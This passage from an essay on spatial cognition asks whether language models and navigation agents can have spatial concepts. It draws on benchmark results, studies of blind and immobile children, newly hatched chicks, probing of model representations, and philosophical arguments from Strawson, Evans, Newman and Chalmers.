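The gap also grew with the number of rooms, as one would expect if poor exploration causes it. In the visual version, GPT-5.2 lost 7.8 points by exploring for itself with two rooms, 11.1 with three and 12.3 with four.

A proper yoked control would give a second copy of GPT-5.2 the log of the first copy's exploration. The result is fairly predictable because the model's connection strengths do not change during the test. All its information about these particular rooms comes from its record of what it has seen, done and written, so a second copy with exactly the same record would have the same internal activity. Choosing its own actions can improve what such a model learns about the rooms only by changing what goes into the record.

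### Maps that decay

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to write down a map at each step, with coordinates for every object seen so far. In the visual rooms, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4 per cent for the positions of objects when it first saw them, but its final maps scored 42.0 per cent. Objects it never found account for part of this drop, but the maps also became less accurate over time. From one step to the next, an object's position on the map became less accurate in about 44 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 38 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The models often replaced a good estimate with a bad one while they were looking at something else.

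A model's written map differs from whatever it uses internally. Models that wrote out a map before answering did slightly worse than those that answered directly, so the models probably had information that their maps left out. Still, models with better maps tended to answer more questions correctly. The models could not reliably build an accurate map, but they could use one, scoring about 95 per cent when Zhang and colleagues gave them the true map.

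In a further test, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the model had explored, then sent it back to find what had changed. In the visual rooms, GPT-5.2 identified 68.0 per cent of the moved objects but only 14.3 per cent of the turned ones. On its new map, 68.9 per cent of the turned objects still faced the old way, compared with 51.1 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro's map.

Zhang and colleagues call this "belief inertia", but poor visual perception probably explains much of it. GPT-5.2 scored only 33.5 per cent for the direction an object faced, even when it first saw the object, and a model that cannot tell which way a chair faces will not notice that someone has turned it. In the text version, where the descriptions stated the directions, both models identified at least 97.9 per cent of the changes and usually corrected their maps, so they can evidently revise a map when they have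 clear information.

### Newer models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) published a harder comparison, *Seeking in Space*, in November. They tested 23 models on 994 questions about real rooms, which the models explored by moving between photographs. The program gave a model the distance it had moved and the angle it had turned, so the model didn't have to work these out. The model could take up to 40 steps, but kept only its starting image and the eight most recent ones.

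Liu and colleagues also gave each model the views from a random walk, forty randomly chosen photographs without positions, and an ideal route past everything it needed to see. The table shows the results for six models, in per cent.

| | No images | Random walk, same limited memory | Random walk, all views kept | Forty random photographs | Own exploration | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
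| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 76.4 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1 | 43.2 | 61.8 | 82.6 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44.2 | 37.8 | 61.4 | 76.9 | 55.1 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 45.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.9 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 40.3 | 67.5 |

With the same limited memory, the four strongest models scored 12 to 26 points higher when they explored for themselves than when they received views from a random walk, evidently because they chose useful places to look. Weaker models chose poorly, and 12 of the 17 open and specialised models found everything they needed less often than a random walk of the same length did, because they turned on the spot or went back and forth between a few views.

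All six models in the table nevertheless did better with forty random photographs than with their own exploration. This is not evidence against acting, because the models could keep all forty photographs in view, and a well-chosen view is of little use to a model that cannot remember it. Forgetting greatly lowered some models' scores. When the images that GPT-6.1 Terra needed had dropped out of its memory, its score on those questions fell from 78 to 26 per cent, mostly because it declined to answer. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

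People scored 82.5 per cent, but they answered from ideal views and did not explore, so their score should be compared with the last column. Three of the models scored higher. The strongest models can therefore reason about a room roughly as well as people when someone else has found the right views, and their scores drop most when they have to find and remember the views themselves.

Better exploration alone would not prevent some of the models' errors. Liu and colleagues included linked questions whose answers had to agree. When the questions compared distances, at most 2.9 per cent of the six models' answers conflicted, but when two questions described mirrored points of view, the answers conflicted in 10 to 37 per cent of cases. For example, a cup on the left from one end of a table is on the right from the other end, and a model does not need to look at the table again to notice that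 its answers conflict.

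## Can a system that has never moved have spatial concepts?

If interaction is necessary for spatial concepts, a learner that never acts cannot acquire them. Nobody can directly test Poincaré's claim about a being that had never moved, because every living creature has moved. Even a newly hatched chick has had to break out of its egg. But researchers can study people and animals that lack part of the usual experience, such as sight, walking, or an earlier view of a room. Language models that have learned only from text are closer to a being that has never moved.

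### A blind child in a playroom

Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984), in *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, studied Kelli, who lost her sight in the weeks after a very premature birth. When she was 31 months old, an experimenter led her twice from her mother to some pillows and back in an unfamiliar playroom, then did the same with a table and then a basket of toys. Kelli then had to walk between the three objects along routes she had never taken. On 8 of 12 attempts she finished inside a 40° wedge around the target, which someone who set off in a random direction would do about one time in nine.

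Kelli wasn't simply following sounds or smells. In another session, the experimenters took her out of the room after training and turned the whole arrangement by 90°. When she came back, she reached an object's new position on four of eight attempts and headed for its old position only once.

Five sighted children of about three, wearing opaque goggles, reached the wedge on 7.4 of 12 attempts on average, so their years of seeing had evidently given them no great advantage. Landau and her colleagues conclude that sight is not necessary for this kind of spatial knowledge. One child's success is enough to support that conclusion, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. The experiment provides much less evidence about movement, since Kelli walked every training route. But like the guided walkers in Chrastil and Warren's maze, she didn't choose the routes.

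Desert ants also take new routes by combining remembered vectors, so Kelli's shortcuts need not have involved a concept. Her use of maps at four and a half is harder to explain that way. An experimenter handed her a piece of cardboard with two wooden blocks glued to it, one standing for her and the other for the toy basket, and told her it was a map, something she had never come across. "It's the pretend room?" she asked. In the formal test that followed, she used such maps to find the basket on 10 of 13 attempts. Guessing among the three possible places would have worked about a third of the time. Kelli could evidently apply what she knew about direction to a piece of cardboard as well as to a room, which is a step towards using it in many different thoughts.

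### Children who have never crawled or walked

*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments with children who have a form of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that severely weakens the muscles. The children were between 20 months and about three years old, and none had ever crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair.

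In the first experiment, the children had to find an object under one of several cups after the tray had turned 180°. Twelve children with the disease did as well as healthy children of the same age. In the second, the object moved out of sight among three hiding places, and the 14 children with the disease did better than the healthy group. The third tested spatial words in French. The children with the disease understood them as well as the others did and used them better, especially those for "in front of" and "behind".

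With groups this small, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. But the children who had never crawled did better in two of the comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a child must move around to learn what "behind" means.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest two reasons for the good results. The first is that the children may pay closer attention to where things are. In the second experiment, they were slower to start reaching on the first trial but not on the next, so weak muscles cannot fully explain the delay. The second reason is that the children rely on other people to move things for them, which gives them a lot of practice with spatial language.

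The second reason complicates the case against interaction, because these children still had some perception-action coupling, though it was limited. They could sit, look around and reach. A child can also change the scene without walking, by asking for the cup behind the box and watching someone fetch it.

Telling others where to go may provide much of what walking does. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes an experiment by Foreman and others in which children aged four to six learned where objects were in a large room. Some walked freely, some walked where an experimenter led them, some were pushed in a wheelchair, and some were pushed in a wheelchair but told the experimenter where to go. The children who chose the route did best, whether they walked or rode.

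The evidence from older children with physical disabilities is less clear. Farran, Critten and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability*, tested 34 wheelchair users and 19 children who could walk independently, all of whom also had special educational needs. The children learned a route through a virtual maze and programmed a route for a cartoon robot, mostly about as well as expected for their general non-verbal ability. The wheelchair users fell below that level only in mental rotation, which required them to say which of two mirror-image monkeys matched a tilted one.

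Nearly all the wheelchair users had cerebral palsy, which results from early brain damage, so the damage could explain their difficulty just as easily as a lack of movement. Adjusting for non-verbal ability might also hide a real effect, because the test used visual patterns and may draw on spatial skill.

### Chicks hatched in the dark

In *Inexperienced newborn chicks use geometry to spontaneously reorient*, Chiandetti, Spelke and Vallortigara tested 20 chicks that had almost no earlier experience of any surroundings. The chicks hatched in darkness and stayed there, mostly asleep, until the test two days later. The first place each chick saw was a rectangular box, in which an object moved to one corner. Newly hatched chicks become attached to a moving object as they would to their mother, and try to follow it.

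The experimenters then covered the chick, put identical objects in all four corners, and turned both the chick and the box to disorient the chick. In a rectangular box, one pair of diagonally opposite corners has a long wall to the left of a short one and the other pair has it to the right, so the shape of the box narrows the choice to two corners. The chicks chose one of those two 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

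The chicks' preference was modest, but it showed no sign of growing over the five trials, so they probably did not learn it during the test. In a companion experiment, chicks that had lived for three days in round cages scored about 59 per cent, as did chicks from rectangular ones. The chicks might only have been comparing each corner with a remembered view, without representing the lengths of the walls, but they had no earlier practice from which to learn that this comparison would help.

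Experience can still affect how chicks use this ability. *Experience and geometry* (Chiandetti and Vallortigara, 2010) reports signs that the shape of the home cage influences whether chicks rely more on landmarks or on the shape of the room when the two conflict.

The experiments are good evidence that an individual can have some spatial ability without learning it by moving around. But a chick's ancestors moved around for millions of years, and natural selection presumably favoured brains that kept track of walls and corners. Jin and Jia's agents got their connection strengths in a similar way, through selection among earlier copies that had acted in mazes. A defender of interaction could therefore say that chicks inherit the results of their ancestors' interaction. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that each learner has to act for itself. The argument also concerns only a practical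 skill, since nobody has shown that a chick can use "left" for anything except finding its way.

### City coordinates in a language model

A language model that learns only from text has no body and no ancestors that moved. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of such models, and trained a linear decoder to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the network's internal activity. With the largest model, the decoder accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of its training.

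They noted that this result could also arise if the network represented only which country a place is in and the decoder learned where each country lies. To test this, they left out one whole country at a time. The decoder then did worse but still clearly better than chance, and it tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right location. They call this weak evidence that the network had learned the geometry.

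*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes the problem look more serious. Barenholtz trained the same kind of decoder on static vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words a word or name tends to appear with. These vectors contain some geographic information that has little to do with travel. For example, British spellings such as "learnt" are associated with places further east, and the names of American universities with places further west.

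| What the decoder read | Variation explained (latitude, longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the vectors for the words in a place's name | 48%, 55% | 3,480 km |
| One static vector for each place | 79%, 79% | 2,448 km |
| Internal activity of the smallest Llama-2 model | 89%, 90% | 758 km |

The language model did best, but mostly because it was better at putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would explain about 96 per cent of the variation. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every decoder did worse than guessing the missing continent's average position. The model ordered places within countries somewhat better than the static vectors did, so it had more information than each place's country. But much of the map came from the decoder, which had received the true coordinates of thousands of other places.

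*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines whether models capture that longitude wraps around the Earth. A place at 179° east is only 2° of longitude from one at 179° west, but a decoder that treats longitude as a straight scale places them 358° apart. A network that represented the Earth as a globe should place them close together.

### Learning "north" from a few examples

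Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models know what "north" means, which is different from knowing where cities are. They showed the models small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with a direction. For instance, a grid with its 1 in the top right corner was labelled "northeast". The models had to work out the labelling from these examples, because their connection strengths did not change.

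In one test, the examples covered only some directions, such as north and east, and the models had to name others, such as south and west. The largest model, GPT-3, was right on its first answer 30 per cent of the time and within its first three answers 60 per cent of the time.

GPT-3 might have memorised from its training text that "north" goes with the top of a grid. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated all the labels together, so that "north" might mean east and "south" might mean west. GPT-3 did just as well, at 29 per cent. When they scrambled the labels, so that north and south were no longer opposites, its score fell to 8 per cent. GPT-3 was evidently using the relations between the words to work out what they meant.

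A score of 30 per cent is low, and the marking was generous, because part of a correct answer could count as correct. However, answers with scrambled labels were marked the same way, so the marking cannot explain the difference. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and much smaller models scored little better than chance, so the low score is a poor guide to what a newer model can learn from text. The experiment suggests that text can supply the relations between directions, and that a few examples can then map the whole set onto a grid. The grids were also text, though, and GPT-3 did not have to navigate.

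### The taxi model's map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences of compass moves through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. The networks had to predict the next move from the starting point, the destination and the moves so far. Their predictions were nearly always legal, and networks trained on efficient routes usually found the shortest path.

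Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why legal moves are poor evidence of a map. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and any column that is not full is a legal choice. If each column holds a thousand discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used stricter tests. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' output, it contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. Forced detours also made the networks much less reliable. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

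*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) overturned that conclusion for the most accurate network, which had learned from random routes. The researchers examined the network's internal activity instead of reconstructing a map from its output. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, a decoder using this activity correctly identified whether the taxi was there at least nine times out of ten.

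The network also represented how the intersections connect. The researchers added the activity pattern for one intersection, supplied a move, and recorded which other intersection's pattern grew most. Out of more than 4,500 possible intersections, this was the correct next one for 76.6 per cent of the streets tested. A separate pattern worked like a compass pointing to the destination. When the researchers set it to a chosen direction, the network steered that way. Without it, the network still made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

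If the map was good, something else caused the failures. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the network's activity. Detours left the taxi far from its goal even after a long journey, which hardly ever happened in training. The signal for the current position then weakened, and the pattern for a different intersection could take over. The network made a move that would have been legal there, like a driver who has an accurate map but has lost their place on it. Removing the competing patterns cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

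This network comes close to providing the comparison missing from Jin and Jia's study. Like the passive subjects in the yoked experiments, it never chose a move during training, but it learned from records of journeys that included every move. It still acquired and used an allocentric map, which is strong evidence that a learner can represent space without controlling its movements.

It is less clear whether any of this amounts to a concept. The network used its map only to continue taxi rides, and its patterns were similar for intersections that allow the same moves, which is a practical way to organise a city. Its moves were compass directions, so the task never required it to track how "left" changes when a taxi turns round.

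### Learning from images

Unlike a list of compass moves, film gives a learner a changing viewpoint. The network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* developed place cells without a motion signal, which suggests that a learner could pick up some spatial structure from something like a film.

Current large models have learned from text and images, and three that Liu and colleagues tested outscored people when someone else had chosen the views. None of these models has walked through a room. But developers also train such models to carry out tasks on computers, so we can't tell from high scores what a system can learn by watching alone.

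### Sharing our concepts through language

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that what a system represents depends on its function. GPT-3's function was to continue texts with likely text, so on his view it represented words and their patterns, not the things the words are about. A medical chatbot's function is to recommend the right treatment, which requires it to keep track of the patient's actual symptoms, even though its only information about them is text.

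The same distinction would apply to a chatbot that guides people through a hospital. It succeeds only if they reach the right ward, so it needs to represent where the wards are. Butlin expects useful chatbots to recombine their representations freely and to consider possibilities that nothing in the latest message suggests, such as a blocked corridor. Such chatbots could meet the generality constraint and Camp's requirement of stimulus-independence.

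Butlin then draws on social externalism, the view that the content of a person's concept often depends on what a word means in their community. People who are wrong about arthritis can still have the concept, because they use the word as others do and would accept correction from a doctor. A chatbot that accepted similar corrections could also share our concepts, despite its very incomplete understanding. Butlin also mentions Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, who can understand a sentence about someone kicking a penalty.

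The taxi network is a problem for the first part of this argument. Its only function was to predict the next item in a sequence, much like GPT-3's, yet it developed a detailed map because a map improved its predictions. A narrow function may therefore be a poor guide to what a network represents. Butlin could answer that the taxi network learned from sequences of moves and places, whereas GPT-3 learned from varied text. The distinction also matters less in practice now that companies train chatbots to give helpful answers as well as to produce likely text.

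Social externalism also seems to work better for some spatial words than for others. A chatbot could defer to us about "north" or "between" as easily as about "arthritis". "Left" is harder, because we normally use it from a position of our own, and Evans thought that a thinker must be able to relate such a position to objective space. A chatbot has no left side, but it can work out what is on a visitor's left, as we can for someone facing us, so it might have part of the concept.

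### Thought without senses, and other people's movements

Chalmers defends a more general claim, that a thinker with no senses is possible. Such a being could do mathematics, for example. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it cannot think. But Chalmers is also inclined to think that perceptual experience anchors part of the human concept of space. If it does, a model could think and still lack some of our spatial concepts. Kelli's abilities suggest that the anchor, if there is one, does not have to be visual.

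Supporters of embodied cognition can reply that text-trained models depend on bodies indirectly. People wrote "turn left at the church" because they had walked past churches, and a model trained on their sentences draws on that experience. Text can preserve spatial structure. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Although Middle-earth is fictional, Tolkien knew from experience what it was like to travel through real places.

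The reply is probably right about where most of the information in text comes from. But it requires only that the learner's sources have moved, not the learner, and people also rely on others for much of what they know. Most of us learned about Antarctica from explorers. A supporter can say that we understand the explorers only because we have made journeys of our own, whereas a language model has made none. That argument is better, but it rests on the constitutive claim that having a spatial concept consists partly in being able to move, rather than on the origin of the text. The evidence from the children who had never walked suggests that this ability could be very limited.

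The taxi network also weakens the indirect version. It learned from random routes that a program, not a driver, generated from a digital street map. People had surveyed the streets and chosen the compass directions, but the program could just as easily have generated routes through an invented city, which would have given the network the same kind of structure to learn.

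## Is what the agent learns about space, or only something with the same structure?

If an invented city could teach a network the same kind of structure as Manhattan, perhaps music could too. In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, Terekhov and O'Regan describe, besides the agent with the sliding retina, one that lives in a world of sounds. It cannot move, and it builds the same "displacements" out of changes in pitch. They call its notion of space false. Whether they are right depends on what makes an internal state about space rather than something else with the same structure.

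### An agent that can only tune itself

The agent has a single hair cell that vibrates when sound reaches it. The idea for such an agent goes back to the philosopher Jean Nicod. The agent can stiffen or loosen the cell's attachment, which changes the frequency the cell responds to most strongly. It receives one signal for the stiffness and another for the strength of the vibration. A note or chord sounds continuously around the agent and occasionally changes to another.

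Suppose the chord consists of 200 and 300 Hz and rises to 300 and 450 Hz, so that every frequency is multiplied by 1.5. The agent scans both chords and pairs each old stiffness with the new one that gives the same vibration. This links the tuning for 200 Hz with that for 300 Hz, and the tuning for 300 Hz with that for 450 Hz. A chord of 240 and 400 Hz that rises by the same interval, to 360 and 600 Hz, fits the same rule. Two such rises multiply every frequency by 2.25, and an equal fall undoes a rise. Transpositions therefore combine and cancel as displacements do, and the agent can compensate for a transposition by retuning its cell.

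For this agent, the musical scale is the unchanging medium, and the interval between a chord and its transposed copy is their relative position. Terekhov and O'Regan compare a piece of music, as the agent would experience it, to a silent film in which objects appear, move and vanish. They support this with a mathematical argument, not a simulation.

It is odd to call what the agent has learned "false", because a notion of space can be false only if it is about space. The agent matches pitches correctly, so it might equally well have a correct notion of pitch. Terekhov and O'Regan also suggest that physical space may not exist and that our own impression of it may be a gross simplification. If only structure mattered, they would have no reason to call the agent's notion false and ours true.

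Pitch has one dimension, and the sound agent has nothing like a whole body to move, but something other than these structural limits must separate its case from a spatial one. A sensor sliding inside a bead that is stuck to a wire would have the same limits, and its positions would still be positions in space.

### Strawson's listener

P. F. Strawson, who taught Evans, had already imagined a world made up only of sounds in the second chapter of *Individuals* (1959). He asked whether a being whose only sense was hearing could think of sounds as existing when it did not hear them. In *Sounds and Other Denizens of Time*, Santarcangelo and Terrone (2015) defend the starting point of this thought experiment. We can hear music through headphones without hearing it as coming from anywhere, so purely auditory experience without space seems conceivable.

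Strawson thought that unheard sounds would need somewhere to be, or at least something that served the same purpose. He proposed a "master-sound", a hum that the listener always hears and that varies in pitch. Suppose a violin is loudest when the hum is low and a drum when it is high. As the hum rises, the violin fades and the drum grows louder, and when the hum falls, the violin returns. The listener, whom Evans named Hero, can then suppose that the violin kept playing at the low end of the hum while he was at the high end. Strawson compared the changing hum to the tuning knob of a radio.

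Evans replied in "Things Without the Mind". According to the London Review of Books' *Existence Unperceived*, he objected that Hero only has to notice that the hum's pitch differs from one time to another. Hero doesn't use the order of the pitches, so he has nothing like a spatial dimension. An example in *Objectivity Without Space*, by the philosopher Pete Mandik, supports this objection by replacing the hum with a washing machine, a saxophone and a crying baby. Hero could still tell two performances of a tune apart by the noise that accompanied each, although the three noises have no order. Mandik concludes instead that recognising a particular thing again doesn't require space.

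Evans offered Hero a better substitute. Suppose Hero finds that he always hears B between A and C. He can then draw a one-dimensional map. He can suppose that he has moved if the sounds he hears change but their order stays the same, and that two sounds have moved if they swap places in the order. Terekhov and O'Regan's sound agent goes further in one respect, because it can also tell whether two intervals are equal.

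But Evans did not think an ordering was enough to give Hero the idea of a sound that exists unheard. Hero would also need some idea of what the sound is like while it is unheard, and of why he fails to hear it. We can explain both because we think of sounds as coming from matter, which has size, shape and mass and takes up space. Strawson replied that Hero might treat the features he hears as basic and build a theory of a world quite unlike ours. The London Review of Books reviewer doubts this, because Hero's mistakes might be too great for anyone to tell whether he knew what he was thinking.

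Mandik's reply is more damaging to Evans. Even if sounds need some underlying cause, Evans seems to give no argument that the cause's properties must be spatial. Mandik separates real space from "quasi-spaces". An object that changes from red through orange to yellow crosses a colour space, but it need not move. The distinction seems right, but Mandik illustrates it with examples and admits that he cannot define it. We would need a definition to decide whether the sound agent learns about space or only about a quasi-space.

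### Newman's objection

Philosophers of science met a more general form of this problem in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of the physical world, not what the things in it are like. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains that the objection depends on a standard convention in logic that any set of pairs counts as a relation.

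Suppose all you know about four things is that some relation joins them in a ring, as the sides of a square join its corners. Now take a spoon, a stamp, the Moon and a sneeze. The pairs spoon and stamp, stamp and Moon, Moon and sneeze, and sneeze and spoon form a ring too. In general, let *R* be the original relation, and let *m* assign a different object to each of the original things. Then

*R*′ = {(*m*(*a*), *m*(*b*)) : (*a*, *b*) is in *R*}

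has exactly the same structure as *R*. Any collection that is large enough will do, so the claim that something has this structure tells you only how many things there are.

The same problem affects claims about networks. If a hidden state represented the rooms of a house just because its patterns were arranged in the same way as the rooms, it would also represent any other collection with enough members.

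One reply is to count only natural relations, or relations that have effects. The spoon's place next to the stamp in an arbitrary list has no effect on anything. The philosopher William Demopoulos objects that scientific theories can make important claims about relations that are not natural. This may be a problem for Russell's view of science, but it matters less for a trained agent, because the spoon and the Moon have no influence on what the agent senses. Researchers who check a decoder against random labels already do something similar, since they don't count a match that they could have produced with an arbitrary list.

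*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two versions of structural knowledge. Someone might know only that there are some relations that make a theory true, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. Or they might know the structure of particular relations without knowing which objects stand in them, which is far from trivial. The second version describes a navigating agent better. An agent that expects a wall after two moves can be wrong, so it has learned more than the number of squares. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that structural knowledge seems to be the most we can hope for. But an agent with such knowledge could have learned the structure of a maze while leaving open whether that structure belongs to a maze or to something else.

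### A maze made of notes

A small maze with three columns and three rows illustrates how much this leaves open. The agent has four outputs, 1 to 4, which move it up, right, down and left. Its input is four digits, one for each direction in the same order, with a 1 wherever a wall or the edge of the maze blocks the way. The agent starts at column 1, row 1, the goal is at column 3, row 1, and a wall fills the square between them.

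We can replace each square with a pair of notes. A flute plays C, D or E for columns 1, 2 and 3, and a cello plays F, G or A for rows 1, 2 and 3. Output 1 raises the cello by one note, output 2 raises the flute, and outputs 3 and 4 lower them. The wall becomes a forbidden pair, D and F, and the goal becomes E and F.

| Input | Output | In the maze | In the duet | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | 1 | From column 1, row 1, go up | From C and F, raise the cello | 0 |
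| 0001 | 2 | From column 1, row 2, go right | From C and G, raise the flute | 0 |
| 0010 | 2 | From column 2, row 2, go right | From D and G, raise the flute | 0 |
| 0100 | 3 | From column 3, row 2, go down | From E and G, lower the cello | 1 |

The network receives only the first and last columns and produces only the second. If it starts with the same hidden state in both worlds, the same first input produces the same next state and output. That output leads to corresponding situations in the two worlds, which supply the same next input, and so on for as long as the agent runs. Training would also change its connections in the same way, because the rewards are the same.

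No test on the network alone could therefore show that it learned a maze rather than a duet. A decoder that reads the agent's column from the hidden state reads the flute's note equally accurately, and an intervention that sends the agent to the wrong square also brings the instruments to the wrong pair of notes. These methods can still show that the agent has a map-like structure and uses it, but not what the structure represents.

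Unlike the list with the spoon and the Moon, the duet could produce the agent's inputs. It is a plausible alternative when the maze is a simulation, because the computer stores a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 1, and a programmer could connect the program to a screen that draws squares or to a loudspeaker that plays notes. Without either, the program is called a maze mostly because its author had a maze in mind.

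Richer worlds are harder to relabel convincingly. If the agent could turn, then after a quarter turn the output for "forward" would have to change the flute instead of the cello, although nothing in music corresponds to this. If it also had a camera, the notes would have to reproduce how objects look smaller with distance and hide one another. A programmer could arrange all this, but the duet would seem contrived. Jin and Jia's agent, which never turns, is unusually easy to relabel, while there would be far fewer natural alternatives to a spatial description for the agents that crossed replicas of real houses.

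### History and function

According to the theories of Dretske and Millikan, a state's content depends on what it carries information about, or on what learning preserved it for. Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, retold in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024), illustrates this. The rivers on Twin Earth contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could be the same inside, yet the person on Earth would be thinking about water and the double about the other liquid.

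Two identical networks could likewise represent different things. If one had learned from a real floor and the other from two real musicians, the first would represent positions and the second would represent notes. The sound agent would then have a correct notion of pitch and no notion of space, so Terekhov and O'Regan would be wrong to call its notion of space false.

An agent's history is less helpful for deciding what its states represent if it was trained entirely in simulation. Only a program containing pairs of numbers affected its inputs, so its states would seem to represent those numbers, or at most virtual positions. Randomly generated mazes do not copy any real place, but some simulations do. Wijmans and colleagues used replicas of real houses, so their agents' states carried some information about where the walls of those houses are.

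The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply theories of this type to neural networks in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that a network's states can be about the world if they have the right causal connection to it and training gave them the function of carrying information about it. The network needs neither a body nor images. On this view, a language model could represent Paris, because its training text traces back to people who visited and mapped the city. A network trained on an invented maze would still have no real place to represent.

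Suppose engineers put the maze network into a robot whose wheels carry out its four moves on a tiled floor. The network's states immediately carry information about the tiles. But training preserved those states for their effects in the program, so on a strictly historical theory they are not yet about the floor, even if the robot reaches every goal on its first day. Supporters of the theory can avoid this odd result by describing the function more generally, as keeping track of the position of whatever the network controls. But an equally general description, keeping track of the state of whatever the network controls, would also cover the flute and cello. Choosing between the two descriptions requires another reason to think the function was spatial.

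### What the agent is able to do

In "Molyneux's Question", Evans held that terms such as "left" and "in front" get their meaning from their complicated connections with what a person does. Grush's *Skill and Spatial Content* develops this into a theory that an internal state has spatial content because it is part of the basis for a skill, such as turning towards something, tracking it or reaching for it. The person doesn't have to use the skill each time, so someone temporarily paralysed can still see a light as up and to the right.

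Grush's best example is the sonic guide, a device for blind people that sends out an inaudible tone and turns the echoes into audible sounds. Distant surfaces give higher notes, and weak echoes give quieter ones. He imagines a woman, Toni, who has used the device since birth. When she hears middle C at a certain volume, she hears an object at a certain distance and can turn to it, reach for it or hit it with a dart. Anyone else who heard the same note through headphones would not know where to throw the dart.

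Toni and the sound agent both rely on pitch, but only Toni's pitches guide movements through space. This explains the difference between them better than structure does. It also explains how several senses, such as Toni's hearing and touch, can be about the same space, because they guide the same body. *The structure of egocentric space* discusses a passage in which Evans wrote: "There is only one egocentric space, because there is only one behavioural space."

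The same paper reports an objection by Dominic Gregory, who finds it bizarre to derive the directions we see and hear from relations to action. Grush imagines Hugh, who since birth has worn goggles that show moving coloured shapes. Nothing Hugh does affects the shapes, and he cannot follow them with his eyes. Grush accepts that, on his view, Hugh would see colours without seeing them as spread out in space, which many people will find just as hard to believe. He admits that we cannot imagine this, but points out that Toni could not imagine hearing middle C without hearing it as somewhere. The comparison makes his view intelligible, but it does not show that Hugh's experience would be like that.

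Evans's view faces the same difficulty as before with the simulated maze. The agent's outputs change two stored numbers. Describing this as moving right assumes that the numbers are positions, but the same change can also be described as raising a flute's note. Evans's view therefore distinguishes Toni from the sound agent, but not the simulated maze from the simulated duet.

This account gives a much clearer answer about the robot, because it counts the network's states as part of a spatial skill as soon as the network can steer the wheels successfully, whatever its history. But because the robot's four moves are in fixed directions, it would have something closer to "north" than to "left".

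Evans's view and the historical theories disagree about what a mirrored robot represents. Suppose a network has learned to steer a robot to goals, and engineers then flip its camera image and swap its left and right motor commands. The robot still reaches its goals, but the unit that used to be active when the goal was on the left is now active when it is on the right. On Evans's view, the unit now represents "right". On a strictly historical view, it still represents "left" until further training changes its function, which would mean that the robot misjudges the side of every goal even though it reaches them all. This favours Evans, at least for the egocentric part of spatial content.

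### Space as whatever does the job

Chalmers's structuralism offers a different answer by denying that the duet and the maze are always competing alternatives. According to spatial functionalism, which he discusses in *Reality+* (2022) and elsewhere, space is whatever plays the role of space. Roughly, this role means that distance affects how readily things can interact, and that a thing moving from one place to another has to pass through the places between. If pairs of notes played this whole role, they would be places.

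Newman's objection does not defeat this view as easily as it defeats Russell's, because a causal role is more than an abstract pattern. Unlike the list that joins the spoon to the Moon, the duet determines what can reach what, though only within the game. There, the flute cannot get from C to E without playing D.

One objection is that this view counts too many things as spaces. If nine pairs of notes make a space, then so do the squares of any board game, and Mandik's distinction between real and quasi-spaces disappears. A functionalist can answer that the space we live in plays a far larger role. An object's distance from us affects how large it looks, how long it takes to walk there and whether we can touch it, and this is true of every object at once. The duet plays only a tiny part of that role. On this answer, being a space is partly a matter of degree, and the sound agent is right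 about something only slightly like space.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poincaré held that we can know things in themselves only indirectly, through the relations between them. If so, nobody's idea of physical space includes more than its structure, and the sound agent differs from us mainly in how much structure it has. Chalmers does not go quite so far, because he thinks perceptual experience may anchor part of the human concept.

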